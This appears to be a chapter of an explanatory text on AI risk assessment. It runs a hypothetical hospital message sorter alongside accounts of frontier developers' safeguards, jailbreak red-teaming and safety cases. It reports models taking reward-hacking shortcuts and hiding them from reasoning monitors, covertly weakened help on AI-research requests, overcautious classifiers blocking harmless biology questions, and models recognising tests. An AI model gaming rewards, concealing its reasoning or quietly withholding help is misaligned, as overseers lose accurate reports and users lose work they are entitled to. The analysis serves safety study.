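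### How much depends on expert guesses

The main objection to such models is that they rely mostly on guesses. The researchers had benchmark scores for AI ability, the best of which at the time were 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. But experts had to judge how solving those tasks would change the number of attackers or the damage they do. Even the figures for attacks without AI are based on little data, because attackers reveal little and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation.

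Experts were also scarce, and only nine of the 43 the researchers approached took part. They covered only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which required up to 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds. For the other models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

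In the ransomware model, using AI estimates in place of human ones made a large difference to some results. The AI's estimates of the chance that each step succeeds were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when estimates are multiplied. If two are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 11. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI's.

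The human experts' estimates were not necessarily right. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently after overlooking it. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's average did not consistently give wider ranges, so some were probably overconfident.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they argue that qualitative methods also depend on judgement and make it harder to examine. With a numerical model, experts can see, for example, that they agree about success rates but disagree about the number of attackers, and then look for data on attackers. A developer that adopts stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold has not estimated the risk, so it can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

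This is a good reason to use the models to decide what to study next, but a weak reason to use them to approve a release, because estimates that differ tenfold could easily include both an acceptable risk and an unacceptable one.

### Severe but rare harms

If the sorter causes about 10 serious harms a year, the hospital can check its estimate against a year or two of records and correct the system after the first few cases. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing 100,000 deaths also has an expected toll of 10 deaths a year. The two risks should not be treated as equal, because the first catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the second system.

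The second estimate is also much less reliable. Whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million cannot be determined from records, yet the expected deaths are 10 a year at the higher chance and 0.1 at the lower. Testing rarely resolves this, because ruling out a rare event takes a very large number of trials.

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) argue in *CORTEX* that fixed scores understate the odds of catastrophic failure, because AI systems and their surroundings keep changing. They propose multiplying likelihood by impact, adjusting the score for factors such as the setting and the system's technical weaknesses, and then simulating how it might vary. This could reveal risks that are hidden in a single grid cell. However, someone has to choose a weight for every added factor, and the data on rare events would still be missing.

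Assessors can at least report more than a typical outcome. In the human experts' results for ransomware, the average increase in risk was higher than three-quarters of the simulated results, because a few extremely bad outcomes pulled it up. These extremes mattered more when the AI was assumed to be more capable. A more informative figure would be the chance that harm exceeds a stated limit, such as the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

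### Harms to rights

Unlike deaths or money, a loss of privacy, an unfair hearing or unequal treatment has no natural unit to count. An international standard on risk assessment, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists as one limitation of grids that assessors find it hard to compare risks with different kinds of consequence. According to the standard, assessors also can't add up several low risks to make a medium one.

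Different kinds of harm have no common unit, so under Canada's directive officials rate each effect by how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. In the 2024 wording, level I effects are brief and easy to reverse, while level IV effects are irreversible and perpetual. The same scale covers rights, dignity, health, income and ecosystems, so officials can compare a wrongly refused permit with a lost payment without putting a price on either.

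How long a harm lasts is a poor guide to how serious it is. A wrongful arrest that lasts one night may be far more serious than a permanent misspelling of someone's name in an archive.

Rights also limit how far a benefit to one group can make up for harm to another. Suppose the sorter halves the average wait for urgent patients. Patients who write in a second language would still face an error rate six times everyone else's, and faster answers for other people would not compensate them. If the hospital included this inequality in a total score, the shorter average wait could cancel it out. The hospital would do better to record the unequal error rate separately, alongside the ten serious harms a year.

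## Choosing measures that lower likelihood or severity

The hospital expects its message sorter to cause about ten serious harms a year. To lower that number, the hospital has to know why the sorter misplaces urgent messages and why the resulting delays harm patients.

### From a hazard to a measure

A finding changes nothing until somebody has the job of acting on it. For each hazard, assessors can write down its cause, a measure aimed at that cause, an owner who must carry it out, a deadline, and a test of success. The hospital's plan might include these entries:

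| Hazard | Cause | Measure | Owner | Deadline | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses a symptom in the last line | The software cuts off long messages | Pass the whole message to the model | Software manager | Before launch | 100 long test messages all reach the model in full |
| An urgent message stays in the routine pile | The model misreads unusual descriptions | A nurse skims every routine message soon after it arrives | Head nurse | First day of use | Nurses find at least 80 of 100 urgent messages that testers hide in the pile |
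| A misplaced message waits all weekend | Managers get no figures on the routine pile, so they cancel the Saturday shift | Report waiting times for that pile, and keep the shift | Operations manager | Before the first weekend | No routine message waits longer than a day |

A measure chosen without knowing the cause of a problem may not fix it. *Our first review*, a study of investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals, describes an incident in which staff gave the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin. One cause was unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The investigators did not explain what had been unclear, and they recommended telling staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting. This added little because the hospitals already shared incidents with staff routinely. The reviewers wanted the investigators to find out how the communication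 had failed and then change that step.

Without an *owner*, everyone can agree that the Saturday shift matters and leave it to someone else. The owner also needs enough authority. A nurse can't fix the length limit if only the software manager can change the program.

When a safety measure has no *deadline*, people stay exposed to the risk for longer. IHI's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, guidance from an American health care nonprofit, notes that the sooner a hospital carries out well-planned actions, the less risk patients face. It also tells hospitals to take immediate steps to limit harm while a formal review is under way. For an assessment before deployment, the launch date is the natural deadline, because a measure completed after launch leaves the first patients without its protection.

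Without a *test of success*, the hospital could record the nurses' check as done even if the check found nothing. Canada's questionnaire has the same weakness.

### The order of preference

Safety engineers prefer some kinds of measure to others, and the US public health agency CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks measures against workplace hazards in five levels. Eliminating the hazard, for example by no longer using a toxic chemical, ranks first. Replacing it with something safer ranks second, and engineering controls such as ventilation or a barrier rank third. Changes to working practices, such as training, rank fourth, and protective equipment such as respirators ranks last.

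For AI, a shorter version with four steps is enough. At the hospital, they might look like this:

1. *Remove the hazard.* The hospital does not let the sorter handle messages about babies, which it was never meant to read.
2. *Redesign the system.* The software passes the whole message to the model.
3. *Add protection.* A simple program moves any message that mentions chest pain to the urgent pile, whatever the model decides.
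4. *Warn and train.* The hospital tells nurses that the sorter makes more mistakes with patients who write in a second language.

The later steps are weaker because they depend on people doing the right thing every time. According to the CDC, the top three levels work without much human interaction, while the bottom two require significant and continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Once the software passes on whole messages, it does so at any hour, but nurses have to remember the warning during busy shifts, and each new nurse has to learn it.

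By this standard, the hospital's most important planned measure is weak. CMPA's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, published by a Canadian association that supports doctors, lists double checks among the "weaker actions", alongside warnings, new policies and training. The sorter misplaces about 100 urgent messages a year among nearly 200,000 routine ones. A nurse would have to skim about 2,000 messages to find each urgent one, and few people stay alert for long when almost everything they check is fine.

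Hospitals nevertheless rely heavily on weak measures. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on health care investigations, found that less than 7% of recommendations might count as strong. In the Hong Kong study, when investigators blamed staff behaviour, they generally recommended discussing the incident at a meeting, re-educating the staff involved or holding a one-off training session. These recommendations followed incidents, while an AI assessment comes before deployment, but assessors are probably also tempted to choose training over a redesign, because training is cheap and needs nobody's permission, while a redesign needs engineers and a budget.

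A stronger measure can be simple. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* gives the example of changing an electronic record so that only a doctor of a certain seniority can authorise changes to the criteria for calling an emergency team. The software enforces a rule that staff would otherwise have to remember.

IHI and the Joint Commission's *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions* both call for at least one strong or intermediate measure for each cause. They accept weaker measures as a stopgap and as a necessary addition to stronger ones, since staff still need to know how to use a redesigned system. The hospital would therefore keep the nurses' check but also try to reduce the model's misreadings, for example by testing a version trained on more of its patients' messages.

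The CDC notes that removing or replacing a hazard may be the simplest and cheapest option during design but can be the hardest to fit into an existing process. The hospital can insist on a longer message limit before it signs the contract, but two years later it might have to pay for a new version and retrain its staff to get one. Engineering controls can cost more than training at first but less to run over the long term.

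The order ranks measures by reliability, but a reliable measure can still be the wrong choice. If the hospital removes the sorter, urgent patients go back to waiting in order of arrival, which also harms some of them. A replacement can also create new hazards, as the lap belt did.

The order of controls is harder to apply to misuse because it grew out of work on accidents. A filter on an AI model, unlike a guard on a saw, has to withstand people who spend weeks looking for a way around it. The CDC says the best engineering controls stop users from modifying or interfering with them, and this is the hardest quality to achieve in AI safeguards.

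### The order in the EU AI Act

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act sets a similar order for developers of high-risk systems:

- They must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as this is technically feasible.
- Where appropriate, they must add mitigation and control measures for risks that they cannot eliminate.
- They must give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

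A developer can't rely on a warning in the manual when a feasible design change would reduce the same risk. When choosing measures against risks from the system's use, it must also consider what deployers are likely to know and where they will use the system, because a warning that suits a radiologist may be useless to a temporary clerk.

The order in Article 9(5) is looser than the CDC's, because eliminating and reducing a risk share the same step. A developer that could remove a hazard entirely might argue that a large reduction is enough. Article 9(5) doesn't list "do not sell" as a measure, but it has the same effect in some cases, since the developer must judge the residual risk acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The second condition matters for a system with many hazards, because risks that each look tolerable could be unacceptable together.

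### Measures for AI, by what they change

AI assessors have a wide choice of measures. Some lower the likelihood of harm, some lower its severity, and a few can do both.

| Measure | What it changes | Lowers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deploying | Whether anyone uses the system | Likelihood | Gives up the benefits, and any harm from the old method continues |
| Narrowing the use | The tasks, places and people the system deals with | Likelihood and severity | Users may drift beyond the limits |
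| Removing training data | What the model knows | Likelihood | Useful knowledge may go too, and a user can supply what is missing |
| Training refusals | How the model responds to harmful requests | Likelihood | The ability remains, and clever prompts may bring it out |
| Filters | Which requests and answers get through | Likelihood | They block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones |
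| Access limits | Who can use the system, and what it can reach | Likelihood and severity | Legitimate users outside the chosen group lose out |
| Human review | Who makes the final decision | Likelihood | Reviewers get tired or defer to the machine |
| Appeal and compensation | What happens after a bad decision | Severity | They help only people who discover the harm and complain |

Limiting where a system is used can lower the severity of harm as well as its likelihood, because it keeps the system out of settings where a mistake would do the most harm. For example, a model might be used to sort messages for a skin clinic, where a day's delay is usually a nuisance, but not for a cardiology clinic.

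Filtering a model's training data and training it to refuse can look the same to a user, since either way the model doesn't help with a weapon, but the two measures fail differently. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so someone who gets past the refusal gets the answer. A model that never saw the relevant documents has less to reveal, but it may find some of the missing information if it can search the web. It may also be less useful to a doctor studying a disease that could be used as a weapon.

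Access limits apply to the system as well as to its users. To reduce the risk of people losing control of AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend limiting where and for what purposes people use a system, the tools and resources it can reach, and the actions it has permission to take. Developers can set these limits now, even though researchers still have a poor understanding of which abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control.

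In their method, assessors first ask whether the system needs a given tool for its task. If it does, they list everything the tool would let the system do, including harmful things, and restrict permissions to the minimum the task requires. The hospital's sorter needs to read messages and change their order, but it doesn't need to delete messages or reply to patients, so the hospital should not let it do either. A faulty sorter could then delay an answer but couldn't send a patient dangerous advice.

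Stix and colleagues note that broader permissions can bring benefits, which people have to weigh against the loss of oversight. A limit that any user can lift with one click works more like a warning than a barrier, and they warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions.

Appeals and compensation apply only after a decision has hurt someone. A person who wrongly loses a benefit payment may suffer far less if an appeal restores it within a week rather than a year. Appeals can also make harm less likely in the long run if the organisation studies them and corrects the underlying fault. But appeals do little about irreversible harm, and compensation cannot make up for a death.

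### The hospital's plan

The hospital chooses two main measures. A nurse skims the routine pile for urgent messages that the sorter misplaced, and the hospital expects this check to catch 80% of them. Staff also read and answer routine messages faster, including on Saturdays. The doctors estimate that the shorter wait would cut the share of remaining misses that end in serious harm from 10% to 5%.

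| Plan | Urgent messages missed per year | Share ending in serious harm | Serious harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Second check only | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Faster reading only | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Both | 20 | 5% | 1 |

The second check makes it less likely that an urgent message goes unnoticed. Faster reading makes a missed message less harmful, though no less likely, because a patient who waits one day instead of three may have a bad night rather than a stroke. If both measures work as well as the hospital expects, they would together reduce serious harms from ten a year to one.

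Using both measures also helps if one works less well than expected. If the nurses caught only half the misses, there would be 2.5 serious harms a year with both measures, compared with five with the second check alone.

If a nurse needs 20 seconds to skim each message, skimming the routine pile takes about three hours a day. If that time is taken from answering urgent messages, the plan could delay care for the patients it is meant to protect.

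It also does not change the inequality between patients. If the check works equally well for everyone, patients writing in a second language will still account for eight of the 20 remaining misses, and their error rate will still be six times everyone else's. Neither measure addresses the cause, which is that the sorter misreads their messages. The hospital could improve the sorter for these patients, or stop using it for them and send their messages straight to a nurse. If they write a tenth of all messages, the second option would give a nurse about 55 messages a day to read in full.

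### Capability thresholds

Developers of general models can't do this calculation for misuse. Some instead use capability thresholds, which are rules written in advance that link test results to the safeguards a model needs before release.

Writing the rule early lets the developer decide what would count as dangerous before it has a finished product and a launch date to protect. Its engineers also know which safeguards they will need, so they can start building them before a model requires them.

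Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives an example involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the company's policy at the time, a model needed stronger protections against both misuse and theft if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, produce or use such weapons. According to Anthropic, the same protections were also required if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below this threshold. The developer therefore has to show that a model doesn't need the protections before leaving them out, which makes sense when tests are unreliable.

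The threshold is imprecise because "significantly help" is a matter of judgement. Companies also set their own thresholds. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from May 2025, objected that such policies were voluntary in the United States. California now penalises large developers that break their own frameworks, but the developers still set the thresholds.

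### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the weapons threshold. But the company still saw some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, so it began preparing stronger safeguards for its next model.

That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside red teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it couldn't rule this out, and further tests would have taken time. It released the model with the stronger protections as a precaution, and said it might remove them if later tests showed they were unnecessary. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less and did not come close to the threshold.

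Anthropic based its choice of safeguards on an analysis of how the harm would come about. Biosecurity experts advised the company that making such weapons takes a long time, often fails and depends on a few difficult steps. A model would help an attacker mostly through many conversations, and much less through single facts such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic therefore aimed its measures at *universal jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its safeguards across a range of questions.

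- *Classifiers*, separate AI models that act as filters, checked requests and answers as they came in and blocked help with biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable conversations.
- Slower, more accurate programs looked through past conversations for jailbreaks that the classifiers had missed. Anthropic also paid researchers to report jailbreaks, and had specialists watch public forums and black markets for them.
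- When someone found a jailbreak, Anthropic planned to strengthen the classifiers against it within days or weeks.
- Organisations that Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions from some of the blocking.
- More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief with a copy could run the model without any filter. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, because the weights are so large that a slow connection would give staff time to notice a theft.

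The precaution was sensible because keeping the old safeguards alone could have led to a mass killing if Opus 4 was as dangerous as Anthropic feared. If the model was less dangerous, the company would only have paid for some extra computing and blocked a narrow range of legitimate requests.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, April to June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic placed a much tighter restriction on a new model because of its hacking ability. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model; it had never before published such an account without putting the model on general sale. Only selected defenders and providers of critical software got access, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

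The aim was to let defenders repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. Such a restriction loses much of its value once other companies catch up, but the repairs last longer because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been fixed, whatever model they use.

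On 9 June Anthropic released a new model of the same class in two versions.

| Version | First users | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Project Glasswing partners | Access for selected organisations only |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | The general public | Classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Project Glasswing partners | Access for selected organisations only, with the hacking classifiers lifted |

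Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a Mythos-level model. The danger had not shrunk since then, because according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, and Fable 5 was the same underlying model. The company had improved its safeguards, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

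When a classifier detects a request in a restricted area, an older, less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. Someone with a harmless question still gets a competent answer rather than a refusal. Because each false alarm does less damage, the developer can also set the classifiers more cautiously.

The evidence at launch was encouraging but incomplete. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and aimed to make them so slow and difficult that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

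### What over-restriction costs, and who pays

A filter set to catch nearly every dangerous request will also catch many harmless ones. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Dangerous requests are probably much rarer than that. Suppose one session in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifiers intervene in 5%. They would interrupt 50,000 out of a million sessions. At most 100 of those would be dangerous, so at least 99.8% of the interruptions would affect people doing nothing wrong.

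Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin". A minor jailbreak may then unlock only requests within the band, while the dangerous requests beyond it stay blocked.

Biologists lost the most from this caution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. In August an update reduced the blocking by about 85%, which mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so scientists still couldn't use Fable 5 for professional biology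 research or drug development. Patients who might benefit from that research also lose out, though nobody can identify them.

Anthropic defends the restriction by arguing that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a fair argument, because biologists could still use the older models and so were no worse off than before the launch. It weakens the longer the restriction lasts, particularly if scientists elsewhere can use equally strong models.

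Exemptions for vetted users reduce the burden of safeguards on legitimate users, but they help some more than others. For Opus 4, Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations that it already had a relationship with and that could show basic security and a record of following its rules. A large drug company can meet these conditions more easily than a new laboratory or a researcher in a poor country.

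Restrictions imposed in a hurry can be even more disruptive. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every user, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

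Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration, so the shutdown probably prevented little harm. The company added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Users who know about a restriction can at least look for another tool. Fable 5's launch documents revealed a restriction that users could not see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model would quietly give weaker help with requests related to building advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher could have run an experiment based on the model's advice without knowing that the restriction had weakened it.

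Both safety experts and critics of the company objected. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while obstructing other people's, which would increase its power over the field. Anthropic had a conflict of interest, because a measure that slows dangerous work can also slow competitors. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the restriction visible.

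## Checking the measures and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The hospital's plan cuts serious harms from ten a year to one only if nurses catch 80% of the sorter's misses and faster reading halves the harm from the rest. Both figures are still estimates, so before launch the hospital has to test the measures, estimate the risk again, and decide whether it can accept the remaining risk.

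### Testing a measure

To pass the hospital's test, nurses must find at least 80 of 100 urgent messages that testers hide in the routine pile. The test must also resemble real work. In normal use, about one routine message in 2,000 would be urgent. If testers hid all 100 in a single week, the proportion would be about one in 40, and people overlook rare things more often than common ones. The testers should spread the invented messages over a longer trial and not tell the nurses when to expect them. They should also record how long the check takes.

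Testing a safeguard against misuse is harder because testers have to imitate people who want it to fail. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence on how well they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and justifies its view that the evidence is sufficient.

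Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates safeguards separately for coverage (the range of harmful requests they recognise) and robustness (how well they withstand attempts to get round them). A filter could recognise every plainly worded request about weapons and still fail against a determined attacker.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could measure robustness:

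1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Members of a red team try to get the model to fulfil them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent.
3. The developer adjusts these curves for safeguards that it tested separately, such as banning accounts, and extends them into a smooth trend.

Suppose the testers get no requests fulfilled in the first 20 hours and five by hour 100. The developer can then estimate how many attackers would persist that long and how much harm they could do, and compare the expected harm with a limit set in advance. This estimate is more informative than a pass-or-fail result because a patient attacker can eventually defeat most safeguards. But it will be too low if real attackers are more skilled than the testers, or if one of them publishes a method that others can copy in minutes.

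### Why two layers protect less than multiplication suggests

The hospital multiplied 100 misses by the 20% that nurses would overlook, and so expected 20 misses a year to remain. It assumed that nurses would spot the sorter's misses as easily as any other urgent message, but some messages mislead both the sorter and nurses. If a patient having a heart attack writes "bad indigestion again, no rush", the message may fool a skimming nurse for the same reason it fooled the sorter.

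Suppose half of the 100 misses share a cause with the nurses' errors in this way, and nurses catch only 20% of those.

| Misses by the sorter | Number | Nurses catch | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message misleads the nurse too | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| Other causes | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **50%** | **50** |

The nurses now overlook 50 urgent messages a year instead of 20. If 5% of these lead to serious harm, the hospital should expect 2.5 serious harms a year rather than one.

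The chance that both layers fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *when the first has already failed*. For the hospital, that is 5% × 50%, or 2.5% of urgent messages. Using the nurses' general failure rate of 20% instead would understate this as 1%.

The planned test could miss this problem. If staff invent 100 urgent messages with clear symptoms, the nurses may find 80 and pass. The 50 real messages that the sorter misplaced in the hospital's earlier test are better material. If testers hide copies of those, the nurses should find about 25. Fifty messages is a small sample, but finding 25 is consistent with a true rate of roughly 37% to 63%, which is well below 80%.

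A second layer helps most when it uses different information from the first. A program that checks a patient's record for heart disease doesn't depend on how the patient describes the pain. An automatic reply that asks "Is it getting worse?" gives the patient a second chance to describe it.

Safeguards on general models have the same weakness. Two filters that each let through 10% of harmful requests would together let through 1% if their failures were unrelated, but up to 10% if they failed on the same requests. Developers often train such filters on similar examples, so some overlap is likely. According to a car safety standard that Khlaaf cites, only a change to the design or a similar factor can remove the cause of a systematic software failure. A second copy of the same design therefore adds little protection. Attackers make the overlap worse by searching until they find a request that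 passes every layer.

### Measures that create or hide a hazard

Suppose the hospital's managers check whether staff are reading routine messages sooner by measuring how soon someone opens each one. On a busy day, staff might open messages without reading them, just to shorten the recorded wait. The report would then show shorter waits even though patients waited as long as before.

Something similar happened in a training run at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

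Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the penalty by reading the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

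In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any released model. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Testers can guard against this kind of error by checking something the measure doesn't directly act on, such as the finished work in Google's case or the time of the nurse's reply in the hospital's.

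A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which led the company to revise an earlier rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A test before launch would not reveal a gap that opened later. To catch such gaps, developers can run a few known harmful requests through each classifier every day and raise an alarm if one gets an answer.

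### Four standards for accepting what remains

Even if its estimate of 2.5 serious harms a year is exactly right, the hospital still needs a standard for deciding whether to go ahead. Organisations use four main ones. Suppose the hospital has set a limit of two serious harms a year, it recorded six a year under the old system, and a rival sorter used elsewhere causes three.

| Standard | What the hospital asks | Result at 2.5 harms a year |
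|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Are there at most two serious harms a year? | Fails |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Has it taken every further measure whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the benefit? | Fails if such a measure remains |
| Benefits outweigh risks | Does the sorter prevent more harm than it causes? | Passes, with 3.5 fewer harms than now |
| No worse than what is already available | Is it at least as safe as the rival sorter? | Passes |

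A *fixed limit* is easy to check and hard to relax once written down. But if the hospital rejects the sorter because it would seriously harm 2.5 patients a year, above the limit of two, and keeps the old system, six patients a year suffer serious harm instead. A limit works best when the organisation responds to a system that exceeds it by improving that system or choosing a safer alternative.

*As low as reasonably practicable* comes from British safety law. In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. British regulators also set an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce. The standard pushes organisations to keep reducing risk, but the organisation that pays for a measure usually also estimates its cost.

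*Benefits outweigh risks* counts what society would lose by refusing. Its main fault is that it can allow harm to one group for the benefit of another. Patients who write in a second language send a tenth of the urgent messages, so they would suffer about 0.6 of the six serious harms under the old system. But they account for 40% of the sorter's misses. If the nurses' check works equally well for everyone, they would suffer one of the 2.5 harms under the new system, while everyone else's harms would fall from 5.4 to 1.5.

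The standard *no worse than what is already available* avoids pointless refusals, because blocking one product achieves little when people can easily get another that is just as dangerous. But each new product becomes part of the comparison for the next. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even though nobody approved a large increase.

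The hospital can use the first three together. A nurse can read the 55 or so daily messages from patients writing in a second language in less than two hours, at two minutes each. This removes one expected harm caused by the sorter, so the total stays within the limit of two if these patients suffer no more than 0.5 serious harms a year. The old system caused 0.6, so the nurse would need to read their messages promptly to achieve that.

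### What the EU and the main developers use

The duty in Article 9 of the EU AI Act is closest to "as low as reasonably practicable", but it refers to technical feasibility instead of cost and gives no number for acceptable remaining risk. If a developer's sorter counts as a medical device, the EU's separate law on medical devices would also require the developer to weigh its risks against its benefits to patients.

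The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models uses limits that each company sets for itself in advance. This stops a company from inventing its standard after seeing the results, but two companies can choose very different limits.

Developers mostly combine limits with comparisons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and keeps its own protections stronger. Under its 2025 framework, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which means comparing the model with what people can already get. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report covers both the absolute risk from its models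 and the risk they add given that other companies' models exist. Mowshowitz is right to welcome this, because readers who saw only the added risk could not tell whether a small addition came on top of a large danger.

None of these thresholds fully states how much harm is acceptable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that all 12 developers they studied scored below 25% for defining the risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. The researchers want each developer to state a maximum probability for harm of a given severity, set a required level of protection for each level of danger, and pause if it can't achieve that protection.

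### Safety cases and how they fail

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones that people can check. The hospital's main claim might be that its original plan will cause no more than two serious harms a year. It would depend on four others:

- Patients send about 2,000 urgent messages a year, according to the hospital's records.
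- The sorter misplaces 5% of them, according to a test.
- Nurses catch 80% of the misplaced messages, according to a test with invented messages.
- Of the messages they overlook, 5% lead to serious harm, in the doctors' judgement.

If all four claims are true, the hospital should expect one serious harm a year. The third is false for the messages the sorter actually misplaces. When the argument is laid out this way, a reader can find the weak claim and ask which messages the testers used. A general assurance that "staff will double-check the results" would make that much harder.

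For advanced AI models, Stelling and colleagues list three common kinds of argument. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes using safety cases to connect safeguard tests to deployment decisions.

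A safety case can reach a correct conclusion from poor evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported it. METR (2026) then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Weak support matters even when the conclusion is right, because the developer may reuse the argument for a more dangerous model.

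Several lines of evidence can also share a flaw, as the sorter and the nurses do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on four smaller claims, from experience with earlier models to an assessment of the current ones, and each reaches only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason.

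One possible shared reason is that models recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, and Bengio and colleagues find that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The conclusion matters a lot because Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

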